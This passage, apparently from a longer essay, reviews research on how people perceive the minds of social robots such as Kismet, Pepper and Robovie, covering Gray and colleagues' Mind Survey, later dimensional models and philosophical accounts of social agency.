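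These cues are enough to make people start treating a machine as a social agent, but some of the effect may wear off. Heyselaar cites a study in which people who talked with a chatbot over three weeks were enthusiastic at first, but found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation, and felt less close to it. Similarly, children initially learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) found across many studies that the effects of a machine's social presence were weaker in long-term encounters.

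Familiarity doesn't always have this result. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* also cites research on people who grieved the loss of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, or of an AI companion that its maker had shut down. They were not responding to something new. But they are a selected group, since anyone who got bored with a companion would have stopped using it before the shutdown.

Kismet's visitors spent only minutes with it, too little time to get bored. Their reactions are good evidence of how people respond to an expressive robot at a first meeting, but a family that had owned one for a year might have treated it quite differently.

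## What kind of mind people attribute to such robots

People can treat a machine as a social agent while having quite different ideas about its mind. Nine-year-old Imani, who planned to give Kismet food and a Tylenol, apparently thought it could feel hungry and ill. By contrast, adults who only read about Kismet in the Mind Survey, an online study reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), gave it a moderate capacity to think and control itself but almost no capacity to feel. The study has shaped most later research on mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to another being.

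### The Mind Survey

Respondents compared pairs of characters drawn from a set of 13: Kismet, a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and the respondent. Each survey asked about one mental capacity or personal judgment, which the respondent picked from a list of 18 capacities and six judgments. One person might decide whether Kismet or the baby was more capable of joy, then whether the baby or the frog was, and so on through all 78 possible pairs. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "much more" for one character to "much more" for the other.

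Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys, about 100 for each question. There were probably fewer respondents than surveys, since anyone could take several. Most respondents found the study through links on psychology websites, and nearly two-thirds were women.

The researchers averaged each character's ratings for each capacity. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why many measurements rise and fall together. They found two, and named them Experience and Agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. A capacity's loading is its correlation with a factor, and many capacities had high loadings on both:

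| Capacity | Loading on Experience | Loading on Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Joy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Communication | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Gray and colleagues report that Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and Agency for 8 per cent. These percentages describe the factors before rotation, which redistributes the same variance between them to make them easier to interpret. Squaring and adding the published loadings shows that each factor accounts for about 48 per cent after rotation. Agency is therefore a larger factor than the 8 per cent suggests. The 88 per cent belongs to a single unrotated dimension on which all 18 capacities have loadings of roughly 0.8 or more. That dimension is closer to a measure of how much mind of any kind people attribute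 than to Experience.

Kismet scored between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on Agency. It was about level with the dead woman on Experience, according to the summary by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. The researchers rescaled the scores from 0 to 1, so a score near zero means only that a character ranked near the bottom of these 13. Respondents may still have thought it could feel a little.

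### Agency without physical action

None of the survey's seven Agency capacities measures physical action, although researchers often define Agency as the capacity to do things, as *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) does. The survey defined self-control as restraining one's desires, emotions or impulses, and communication as conveying thoughts or feelings to others. Planning comes closest to physical action because its definition included working toward a goal, but a person can do that by dictating letters. Someone paralysed from the neck down could rank at the top on all seven, and a forklift would probably rank at the bottom. Kismet's lack of arms and legs therefore did not directly count against it.

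It would be natural to conclude that Kismet ranked well on Agency because it could communicate. The way Gray and colleagues calculated the scores makes this doubtful. They gave each of the 18 capacities a weight and added up the weighted ratings. They did not publish the weights, but a standard formula gives approximate values:

W = L(LᵀL)⁻¹

Here L is the full table of loadings and W is the table of weights. For Agency, self-control gets a weight of about +0.31, memory +0.24 and communication only +0.07. Hunger's weight is negative (−0.24) because the method keeps the two factors uncorrelated, so it has to subtract what they have in common.

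A character's Agency score rose if it seemed incapable of hunger. A hunger rating well below average raised the score about as much as a memory rating equally far above average. Kismet presumably ranked very low for hunger, so part of its Agency score may reflect only that it was not an animal.

### A photograph and two sentences

The survey showed respondents a photograph of Kismet and a short text close to Breazeal's own descriptions, so they did not need to have met the robot. The text introduced Kismet as one of a new class of "sociable" robots, and said that it "perceives" social signals and answers with "his own signals" through gaze, face, posture and babble.

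"Perceives" already suggests a mind, and "his" suggests a person or a pet. The text about the man, by comparison, described him only as a thirty-year-old accountant in New York. Kismet's description may have raised its scores by describing its abilities. It may also have lowered them by stating that Kismet was a robot, a fact that a visitor absorbed in play might have stopped thinking about. Without a second version of the text, it is impossible to tell which effect was larger.

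A photograph also cannot respond to anyone, and contingent responses were among the cues that most affected how people treated simpler objects. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* reports in its title that framing and behaviour influenced mind perception "in Virtual but not Real-World Environments". If that is generally true, results from pictures may not apply to robots that people meet. The Mind Survey is good evidence of what its respondents thought about a robot like Kismet in the abstract, but much weaker evidence of what the women who felt guilty about scolding Kismet believed about its feelings.

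### Punishment and harm

In one of the six personal judgments, respondents imagined that both characters had caused a person's death and chose which deserved punishment more. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated with Agency at 0.82. In another, respondents chose which character they would find it more painful to harm if they had to harm one, and these answers correlated with Experience at 0.85.

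The results fit the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. People seem to blame beings that can think and control themselves, and to be reluctant to hurt beings that can feel. The results also imply that a being like Kismet, with moderate Agency and hardly any Experience, should seem a better target for punishment than for sympathy. This is strange, because it is hard to see how anyone could punish something that cannot feel.

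The harm question measured how painful respondents would find the act, not whether they thought it would wrong the victim. A person might find it more painful to hurt their own dog than a stranger and still think hurting the stranger is worse.

The correlations are also imprecise, because each is based on only 13 characters. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94 for punishment and from about 0.56 to 0.95 for harm. Even these ranges depend on treating the characters as a random sample of beings, but the researchers deliberately chose a varied set, which included God and a frog.

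Ladak and colleagues tested the pattern on more machines by asking 975 people in the United States to each rate half of a set of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. As in the earlier pattern, Experience predicted the AI systems' moral patiency more than twice as strongly as Agency did. But the two predicted moral agency about equally well, so blame depended on more than Agency.

### How many dimensions there are

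Thirteen characters are also very few for a factor analysis of 18 capacities. Each correlation between two capacities, such as pain and joy, is calculated from only 13 pairs of averages, one pair per character. More respondents would make the averages more precise but would not add characters. The result therefore depends heavily on which characters the researchers chose. A survey with several robots and no God or fetus might have produced different factors.

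Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, raise a more basic objection. Each respondent in the Mind Survey judged many characters on one capacity at a time. If one group ranked cars by price and another ranked them by top speed, the two lists would be similar, but this would not show that anyone thinks price and speed are the same kind of thing. Likewise, similar rankings for pain and joy show how people tell characters apart, but not necessarily how they think a mind is organised.

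Weisman and colleagues turned the task around and had people judge 40 capacities of a single character. In the first study, 200 people judged a beetle and 205 judged a robot. They chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and the disagreements reveal which capacities people tend to grant or deny together. Three further studies included a direct replication and one with 21 different entities. All four produced the same three groups:

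- Body covered hunger, pain, tiredness and fear.
- Heart covered embarrassment, pride, guilt, understanding others' feelings and telling right from wrong.
- Mind covered remembering, recognising someone, seeing, hearing, communicating and working toward a goal.

The seven Agency capacities were divided among heart, mind and body. Self-restraint, morality and understanding feelings were grouped mainly with the heart, while memory, communication and pursuing a goal were grouped with the mind. Having thoughts was split between heart and body. But when Weisman and colleagues went back to comparing characters, they easily reproduced Experience and Agency, even with their own 40 capacities. Both results seem real, but they answer different questions.

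In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also objects that Agency is a mixture, since memory and morality are not obviously forms of agency. He ran several studies in which each person judged one agent, such as an adult, a cat or a home-care robot, on 28 to 60 capacities. To decide how many dimensions to keep, he mostly used parallel analysis, which shuffles the data hundreds of times to see how large a dimension can arise by chance.

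Bertram Malle usually found three dimensions in the mental capacities people attribute to robots and other agents. Affect combines bodily sensations with emotions. Moral and Mental Regulation includes values, planning and understanding other minds. Reality Interaction includes perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. When he asked what capacities people would *want* a robot to have, the first two dimensions each split in two, making five.

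| Study | Dimensions | Where communicating belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Experience, Agency | Agency, and almost as strongly Experience |
| Weisman and colleagues | Body, heart, mind | Mind |
| Malle | Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, Reality Interaction | Reality Interaction |

Malle's scheme is particularly useful for Kismet because it includes movement, which the Mind Survey left out. In his second study, people who thought an agent could communicate also tended to think it could move, see and learn, whether or not they thought it could tell right from wrong.

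Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions mind perception has. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, had the same participants evaluate all the entities, and concluded from four studies that a single dimension fits best. This is easier to reconcile with the Mind Survey given that one unrotated dimension accounted for much of that survey's variance. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found Experience and Agency in two North American samples, but in Fiji they found a third factor concerning social relationships. A robot built for social exchange might score quite differently in a survey that measured this factor.

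*Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* points out that most of the schemes with several dimensions still separate bodily feeling from thinking and control, so it is fairly safe to say that respondents saw Kismet as better able to think than to feel. But people associate hunger and pain with a living body. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, argue that people sometimes see a mind in a machine even though they cannot credit it with such biological capacities. Someone might think that Kismet could be a little lonely and still be sure that it never got hungry, and their Experience score for it would mostly reflect the judgment about hunger.

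### Other robots

Ladak and colleagues describe a later survey that asked people to rate 24 characters, including humans, animals, objects, and real and fictional robots. The real machines included Roomba (a vacuum cleaner), Beam (a screen on wheels for video calls), and the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas. Of these, people rated Sophia and Atlas highest and Roomba and Beam lowest. They saw more Agency but less Experience in each machine than in a human fetus.

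The ratings varied considerably between robots, even among the real ones, so Kismet's ratings do not represent robots in general. They also differed with the respondent's age. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a generational shift toward accepting that robots can think and feel, but a single survey cannot rule out that people change their minds about robots as they get older.

In this survey, every real machine ranked below a frog on Agency, whereas Kismet had ranked above a chimpanzee in the Mind Survey. Ladak and colleagues also found that people rated all 14 of their AI systems below an ant on Agency, and far below a chimpanzee. People may have become less impressed by machines since 2007, but the methods probably account for much of the difference. Ladak and colleagues averaged two direct ratings, for planning and self-control, so being unable to feel hungry could not raise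 a machine's score. Kismet's moderate Agency score may have been partly a result of how the Mind Survey was scored.

### When a machine seems to feel

Many people feel uneasy about robots that look almost human, an effect called the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that these robots disturb people because they seem able to feel, and people expect machines to think but not to feel.

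In one experiment, 120 people from subway stations and dining halls watched 12 seconds of Kaspar, a child-sized robot with a lifelike face. Half saw the face, and the others saw only the wiring at the back. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for Experience, the capacity to feel, was 1.71 with the face and 1.30 without it. Average unease was 1.77 with the face and 1.32 without it. Agency hardly differed. A face can therefore make people more willing to say that a robot feels, though these viewers still mostly thought that Kaspar did not.

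The second experiment used a computer with no face. Forty-five people read about a powerful computer that was either ordinary, able to plan and control itself, or able to feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". Average unease was 1.22 for the ordinary computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel. In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man. They were more uneasy if he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than if he could not plan (1.98) or was normal (1.88).

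The difference in the second experiment is large, even with only about 15 people per group. But a supercomputer that feels fear and hunger is worrying partly because it might do something drastic. Testing a machine that felt only contentment would have shown more clearly whether feeling itself was the problem. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) also describes the later evidence as mixed.

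Kismet's visitors wanted to comfort it when it looked frightened or sad. Its cartoonish looks may have helped keep them from feeling uneasy. Gray and Wegner distinguish between talking as if a car is upset and believing that it really is. Many of Kismet's adult visitors may have responded to its sadness as people respond to a sad character in a film. If so, its sadness would not have violated their expectations and made them uneasy.

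### Waving and jogging

The Mind Survey described Kismet's social signals in words. *Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether seeing such signals affects the kind of mind people attribute. A hundred and sixty people in Ankara sat in front of a screen that turned transparent for six seconds at a time. Either a human actor or Pepper, a humanoid robot, stood behind it and performed one of eight actions. Four were communicative (waving, saluting, blowing a kiss and playing peek-a-boo). The others were drinking, driving, jogging and shooting an arrow. After each action, participants classified the performer as high or low in Agency, defined as the ability to do, or in Experience, the ability to feel.

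Participants chose "high" for Experience more often after communicative actions. Their answers for Agency did not differ reliably (p = 0.063), though they took longer to decide and moved the mouse more hesitantly. They rated the robot and the human similarly on Agency, but rated the robot lower on Experience.

This suggests that communicating makes a performer seem more capable of feeling. But the reported effect combines the results for Pepper and the human, so it may have been weaker for the robot alone. Blowing a kiss and playing peek-a-boo are also affectionate, and an angry gesture would have helped to separate the effect of communicating from that of seeming friendly. An earlier video study that Pekçetin and colleagues cite found that communicative actions raised Agency ratings instead.

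The experiment is also weaker evidence about physical action than it might seem. Pepper could hardly have driven a car or shot an arrow behind a curtain, so these actions were presumably mimed. Participants were therefore comparing gestures addressed to somebody with gestures addressed to nobody, and neither kind moved any object.

### Robots and programs that talk

Kismet babbled, but many machines now converse fluently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls one possible result linguistic pareidolia. People may sense a mind behind coherent, responsive text, just as they see faces in clouds. If so, people should rate talking machines higher, perhaps especially on Experience when the machines discuss feelings.

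Participants in a study by Ladak and colleagues attributed little Experience to AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 100, no system averaged above 17, compared with 97 for an adult human. ChatGPT's Experience ratings did not differ reliably from those of a rock. Replika, a companion chatbot, and the talking robot Sophia scored slightly higher. The highest score, 16.9, went to Jennie, a robotic puppy that responds to touch and sound with movements, facial expressions and animal noises. Jennie also had the lowest Agency score of the 14 systems, at 21.9.

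Jennie, the most Kismet-like of these machines, does not use words. A furry, expressive body seems to raise ratings of Experience more than fluent language does. This fits the finding, cited in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), that people attribute more emotional capacities, but not more cognitive ones, to social robots than to robots built for economic tasks. It also suggests that Kismet might have scored poorly on Agency if participants had rated it alongside Jennie. But these participants, like the respondents to the Mind Survey, saw only a picture and two sentences.

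Using a talking machine may somewhat change how people rate its mind. Ladak and colleagues describe a study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both dimensions after seeing its answers to three prompts. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had people chat with a Replika character for 15 minutes. Before the chat, participants gave AI in general an average of 4.24 for Agency and 2.31 for Experience on a seven-point scale. Afterwards they gave the character 3.92 and 2.29. The two sets of ratings concern different things, so they do not measure a change of opinion, but the personal conversation apparently did not persuade most people that the character could feel.

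Averages can hide a minority who think otherwise. In a nationally representative American survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10 per cent of people said that ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences. Banks and Li cite other work suggesting that a majority may attribute genuine mental states, or even consciousness, to AI. These results are hard to compare, because someone who thinks a chatbot has very slight experiences could answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question and still choose a very low number on a scale.

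None of these studies isolates the effect of giving a robot language. Sophia and Jennie differ in their faces, bodies and purposes as well as in whether they talk. A better test would have people meet two versions of the same robot, one that babbles and one that converses, with the same face and equally quick responses. People would also need to be asked about hunger, loneliness and joy separately, so that doubts about hunger in a robot with no stomach did not determine the overall result.

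## Whether communicating is a way of acting

Kismet could not touch anything around it, but its visitors shortened their sentences, waited for its answers and changed their tone of voice. Whether this made it a social agent or it only appeared to be one depends on what acting requires, which researchers often leave open. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, found at least 45 papers from one conference series between 2011 and 2020 that used the terms "social agent" or "social agency", often without defining them.

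### Agents, levels and face

Jackson and Williams define a social agent as an agent that is capable of social action. They take their three conditions for agency from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had proposed them for moral agents:

- An agent is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- It is autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to anything.
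- It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another, as learning does.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of facts an observer considers about it. At the user's level, the observer considers only the robot's looks and behaviour. At the architecture level, the observer also knows what controls the robot, including any human operator, but not how each part works. The developer's level includes the algorithms. Jackson and Williams give the example of SnackBot, a delivery robot whose operator chose where it went and what it said. SnackBot is a social agent to a customer, but to someone who knows about the operator it is not an agent by itself, though the robot and the operator together might be.

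Their definition of social action comes from the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. A person's face is the public self-image that they want to keep up. It includes a wish for approval, which an insult threatens and a compliment affirms, and a wish for freedom, which a request threatens because it asks for time or effort. Brown and Levinson described the weight of a threat as a sum:

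W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. The threat to face depends on all three, though nobody can measure them exactly. Asking a stranger for a loan, for example, threatens face more than asking a sister for the salt.

A social action is any action that threatens or affirms somebody's face. Almost all communication does this, since speaking to someone treats them as worth addressing and takes some of their time. Jackson and Williams allow an exception for a self-driving car's turn signal, which the car gives whether or not anybody is there to see it.

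They mention Kismet as a robot that can communicate but do almost nothing else. A happy expression when somebody enters affirms that person's face, and a disgusted one threatens it. They write that Kismet could also count as an agent "given the right behaviors", but do not discuss whether it meets the three conditions.

### Whether Kismet met the conditions

Voices and movements changed Kismet's state, so its surroundings could act on it. It is less obvious that Kismet could act on its surroundings, because it could not move anything outside its own body. It therefore met the first condition, interactivity, only if its surroundings included people and if changing what they did by communicating with them counts as acting on them.

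Kismet was autonomous in this sense. Its social drive rose when nobody was there, and its fatigue built up while it was awake. It was autonomous even at the developer's level, because Breazeal programmed both drives to change this way.

Adaptability depends much more on the level. Visitors who kept thrusting an object at Kismet saw its startled recoil turn into annoyance, and could reasonably think it had learned something about them. Breazeal knew that only some numbers in the program had changed. Jackson and Williams do not count this as adaptability at the developer's level. For the same reason, they do not count most current robots as adaptable at that level, including those that run on neural networks nobody fully understands.

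A thermostat shows the difference between changing a rule and changing a setting that the rule uses. Suppose someone turns it up from 18 to 21 degrees. A person who sees only when the heating comes on will think the rule has changed from "heat below 18" to "heat below 21", while a person who knows about the dial will say the rule was always "heat below the setting". Kismet's drives worked like that dial, changing its behaviour but not its rules. Even the version that stored sounds children had taught it did so by a fixed procedure.

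At the developer's level, Kismet was therefore what Jackson and Williams call a social actor, which can affect people's social face but is not a full agent. To a visitor, it was a social agent, at least for a while. Jackson and Williams consider only what people can observe over a fairly short time, and someone who came back every week would have noticed that Kismet never recognised them. At the architecture level, Kismet has a stronger claim to agency than SnackBot because no operator controlled it.

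The developer's level may be too strict. Someone who knew enough about the brain could also describe human learning as a change of state under fixed physical laws. Jackson and Williams answer that a level at which nothing in the universe is an agent is useless for discussing agency. But this suggests that robots fail the test partly because people know how robots work but not how brains do. A simpler reason to deny that Kismet was adaptable is that it learned nothing about the people it met.

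Jackson and Williams suggest testing whether people judge a robot differently after learning more about how it works. Scassellati's demonstration of Cog to thirty children was close to such a test, and it hardly changed their beliefs about what the robot could think and feel. He did not ask about social agency, but the result suggests that ordinary judgments may not follow these levels closely.

### Acting through people

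A patient who cannot move can get a nurse to open a window. A baby who cannot crawl can get a toy by reaching for it, because an adult hands it over. Both change their surroundings by getting someone else to act.

Breazeal designed Kismet's displays to draw a person to a distance that suits its cameras, an effect she calls social amplification. If a visitor leans in too close, Kismet's social drive moves into the overwhelmed range and the robot shrinks back. When the visitor steps away, the cameras can see the whole face again, the drive returns to balance, and Kismet relaxes. Kismet has helped change its surroundings without pushing anyone.

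This is how Breazeal meant the robot to work. The filmed sessions are better evidence about how people spoke to Kismet than about how far away they stood. When Kismet looked sad after a compliment, the woman talking to it changed her voice until it smiled. Its sad expression had changed the sounds reaching its microphone, and those sounds led it to smile.

A more recent robot arm can defend its space physically. In *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach* (2025), a discomfort variable changes with the person's distance, and the arm makes an avoidance movement when the variable passes a limit. The design includes both withdrawing and pushing the person away. A visitor could ignore Kismet's expression more easily than a push, but making a request is still an action even though people can refuse it.

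A serious objection to this argument is that if changing one's surroundings through people is enough for social agency, smoke alarms and crying dolls are social agents too. A smoke alarm gets people to open the windows until the smoke clears and the alarm stops. A doll that cries until somebody puts a bottle in its mouth does much the same.

Jackson and Williams exclude dolls because, unlike robots, they cannot vary what they do according to how an interaction is going. This rules out a rag doll but not clearly the doll with the bottle, which does respond to one thing. Their turn-signal example suggests that a better test is whether a signal is addressed to anyone. A smoke alarm fails this test because it sounds whether or not anyone is home. Kismet's fear often fails it too, which is a problem for the argument, since a toy swinging on a string could have frightened it with nobody in the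 room.

Kismet's routine for calling someone over is a better example of acting by communicating than its withdrawal is. The robot directed the call at a particular person, and what it did next depended on whether that person came. Its signals for taking turns also depended on someone else's speech.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, make a similar distinction when they discuss a driver who pleads with a car that won't start. The car does not respond, so the two do not coordinate and are not interacting socially. A family and its smoke alarm do not coordinate either, in the sense of adjusting to each other. Kismet and its visitors did adjust to each other, if only in taking turns to speak.

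A stricter definition would still exclude Kismet. According to Jackson and Williams, Cristiano Castelfranchi holds that social action requires a goal and beliefs about how the action will serve it. Kismet's fear response, as Breazeal describes it, included no representation of a visitor stepping back. Jackson and Williams reject Castelfranchi's requirement because users cannot observe a robot's goals. That is a good reason to leave goals out of a theory of how robots appear to users, but a weaker reason to leave them out of an account of what Kismet was doing, which could depend on something visitors couldn't see.

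Kismet's communication was probably a way of acting in a modest sense. It changed what people did, and some of its signals were fitted to a particular person and to that person's response. Kismet differs from the crying doll in degree, but the difference is large.

This also makes it harder to accept Jackson and Williams's suggestion that Kismet could be social without being moral. They borrow a definition under which any agent that can harm or benefit someone is a moral agent, whether or not anyone could sensibly blame it, and they reason that a robot that can do little except communicate can hardly do either. But eight-year-old Eugene looked ready to cry when Kismet stayed silent. If Kismet was an agent and could hurt a child's feelings, it was a moral agent in this minimal sense, even without arms.

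### Commitments and responsibility

The philosopher Raul Hakli denies that robots are autonomous agents in the sense that social interaction requires. For him, an autonomous agent must not only change state unprompted but also be something that others can properly hold responsible, because social interaction typically involves commitments. Two people who agree to meet at noon owe it to each other to turn up, and either can complain if the other does not. Kismet sometimes interrupted visitors, but it had no obligation to apologize to them.

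Programmers can make a robot's behaviour resemble cooperation, and people can coordinate with the robot by attributing social abilities to it. Hakli calls this a social stance, and he does not conclude that people should stop treating robots as partners. The social stance extends Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Visitors who waited for Kismet to finish its turn were taking something like a social stance, and it worked, although in Hakli's view Kismet was not really taking turns with them.

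Jones (2017) also sets a high standard in *What makes a robot 'social'?* She argues that an authentically social robot would need a "voice", which involves taking a personal stance in a dialogue and having others recognise it. Kismet could look disgusted by a toy, but it could not defend that opinion or change its mind when someone disagreed.

Babies are a problem for both views. A newborn cannot make a commitment or defend an opinion, yet its mother takes turns with it during feeding. Hakli could reply that he is describing typical social interaction, or that the baby is becoming a partner. Kismet was not becoming one, because it did not learn. His disagreement with Jackson and Williams is partly verbal, because they use "autonomy" for something much weaker and deliberately leave responsibility out of their theory. The two sides would still disagree about whether Kismet's exchanges with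 visitors were really social.

### Agency from one moment to the next

Other researchers look for agency in the exchange rather than in the robot. Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022), in *When a Robot Comes to Life*, start from the idea that a movement becomes a particular action when somebody else treats it as that action. If a friend mistakes a twitch of your eye for a wink and winks back, and nobody corrects the mistake, the twitch counts as a wink in that exchange.

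Six families in Sweden each spent a week or two with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with wheels, a small forklift and animated eyes. The paper analyses sixty seconds in one of their homes. The robot had just scanned the face of a visitor, Niklas, and could match it to his name, which someone had entered in a phone app. Cozmo made a sound, rolled toward him and said "Niklas". He turned to it and answered, "yeah, hello". By answering, he treated Cozmo's actions as a greeting and Cozmo as the one who had greeted him. In the same minute, people also treated Cozmo as acting jointly with a human, as something whose abilities they could test, and as a mere object.

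On this view, a robot can be an agent without having arms. When Kismet raised its brows and a visitor began to speak, the visitor made the movement an invitation by responding to it. If the visitor then turned to the experimenter to ask how the motors worked, Kismet became a machine for as long as that conversation lasted. One minute with one family shows that such changes can happen quickly, but not how often they happen.

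Alač, Movellan and Tanaka (2011), in *When a robot is social*, found that even a switched-off robot could briefly become the centre of social activity. They followed RUBI, a robot that Movellan and Tanaka were developing with toddlers at a preschool. One day, when its batteries could not run its computers, the adults turned their backs on it and began teaching the toddlers to hand over toys, a game they would later play with the robot. Without speaking, a boy named Greg set off a series of actions that brought the whole group's attention back to RUBI. In another session, the toddlers showed little interest in the robot when an experimenter pretended not to be paying attention. Alač and colleagues conclude that a robot's social character depends partly on where people are and what they do, although they agree that its design is crucial.

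These cases are good evidence that Kismet did not create its social encounters alone, but they are less helpful for deciding what it contributed. If people can give a switched-off robot social agency, they can presumably do the same for a doll, so the account must also explain why a working Kismet was different. The account also leaves little room for people to be wrong, as six-year-old Chi was in treating Kismet's babble as Korean.

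### Kismet as a depiction

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) ask how people can greet a robot and feel sorry for it while knowing that it is a machine. They answer that people treat a robot as they treat a puppet. Michelangelo's *David* is a piece of marble, a statue of a man, and the biblical David preparing to fight Goliath, and viewers can think about any of the three. Similarly, Kismet was metal and motors, a set of parts that people read as a face, and a small creature with moods. According to Clark and Fischer, visitors interacted with the creature while staying aware of the machinery. One child took Kismet's bare metal frame for hair, making it part of the creature.

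People imagine a robot's character as being in the room with them, whereas the audience at *Hamlet* imagines being in Denmark. The robot's character can do real things. If the humanoid robot Asimo kicks a ball, the ball really moves. Kismet's character could likewise get a real answer from a person.

Clark and Fischer's most useful example is Smooth, a robot that served water to three Danish adults. It had no arms, but when it said "Cheers!", a woman lifted her glass, said "Cheers" and laughed. Soon afterwards she spoke to her companions in Danish, which the robot had not used. This would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. She accepted a toast from a robot that could not lift a glass, then stopped treating it as someone she might offend. Clark and Fischer think people do this easily because they know that only some features of a depiction count.

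Clark and Fischer also point out that not everyone plays along. In one study, 97 per cent of participants returned the greeting of a humanoid robot called Robovie. In other studies, 78 per cent returned a greeting from the robot Smooth, and only 40 per cent returned one from a robotic wheelchair. Clark and Fischer take these differences as evidence against Reeves and Nass's view that social responses are automatic. But the robots and settings differed, and an automatic response need not be equally strong in everybody.

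In the Robovie study, 60 per cent of the 90 participants, aged 9 to 15, said that Robovie had feelings, and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that the first answer was about the character and the second about the machine. This is plausible, but the two answers are consistent without that distinction, because people also sell animals that have feelings, such as dogs.

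Several critics replied that people see robots as real social agents, especially when they interact with them. Clark and Fischer answer that seeing something *as* a real agent implies that it isn't one. Their answer misses the point, because a duck that lands beside a wooden decoy does not think of it as a depiction. Malle and Zhao (2023) rightly distinguish the philosophical claim that robots are only depictions from the psychological claim that people think of them that way. The decoy shows that the first claim can be true when the second is false. Some of the children who met Kismet may not have thought of it as a depiction either. Mandi, for example, thought it was a baby girl. Clark and Fischer accept that children need years to understand depictions fully.

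It may be hard to tell which adults are pretending. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, doubts that people can accurately report whether they think of a robot as a depiction. Clark and Fischer reply that pretending takes little effort once it has begun, just as a reader does not have to become absorbed again with every sentence. Even if so, this does not make people's reports more reliable. Sudden changes like those of the woman with the water glass are better evidence, because they show that she could stop treating the robot as a guest whenever she liked.

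*Who's there?* argues that people have limited social abilities too, and that all social interaction involves depicting roles, as when a waiter plays the part of a waiter. If this is right, something can depict a social agent and also be one. Clark and Fischer point out that a server at a bakery is still a particular person after work, while the robots they know of can play only one part. They also define a genuine social agent as a living being, which excludes Kismet whatever it could do. Their theory is a persuasive account of many adults' attitude to such robots, but that definition assumes an answer to the question of what Kismet was.

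### Arms or memory

None of these accounts makes physical action a condition of social agency. They do have different implications for what would have changed if Breazeal had given Kismet arms, or a memory for the people it met:

| Account | Kismet with arms | Kismet with a memory for people |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Williams | More ways to help or harm, but no more adaptable | Adaptable to regular visitors, but to its developer only if its rules changed |
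| Hakli | Still not an autonomous agent | Still not one, unless others could hold it responsible |
| Pelikan and colleagues; Alač and colleagues | More movements that people could treat as actions | More such actions, such as greeting someone by name |
| Clark and Fischer | A depicted creature that can handle objects | A depicted creature that can build on earlier conversations |

Memory would probably have strengthened the case for calling Kismet a social agent more than arms would have. Clark and Fischer hold that a social robot must be able to build up shared knowledge with particular people, and Kismet could not do this. It could get a visitor to come closer or wait for an answer, but it could not refer to anything they had done together the day before.

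## How people treat expressive robots

Some of the women who scolded Kismet felt guilty afterwards, though they had only been asked to speak sharply to it. In later experiments, people have watched an experimenter shut a robot in a closet, or have had to decide whether to switch a robot off or hit it with a mallet. When an experimenter tells people to hurt a robot, most do it, often after hesitating for a few seconds. They hold back more often when they have a choice and the robot shows distress, and even a wordless cry can have this effect.

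### Robovie in the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children each spent about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a talking humanoid robot. There were thirty children each aged 9, 12 and 15. Robovie showed them an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A hidden operator controlled it, but 81 per cent of the children rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was doing so. Just after seeing an adult treat the robot badly, most of the children thought that it had feelings and that a person could sell it.

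A second experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and told it to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair and said it wanted to keep playing. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that it didn't matter to Robovie. Robovie said this hurt its feelings and it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter led it by the arm into the closet.

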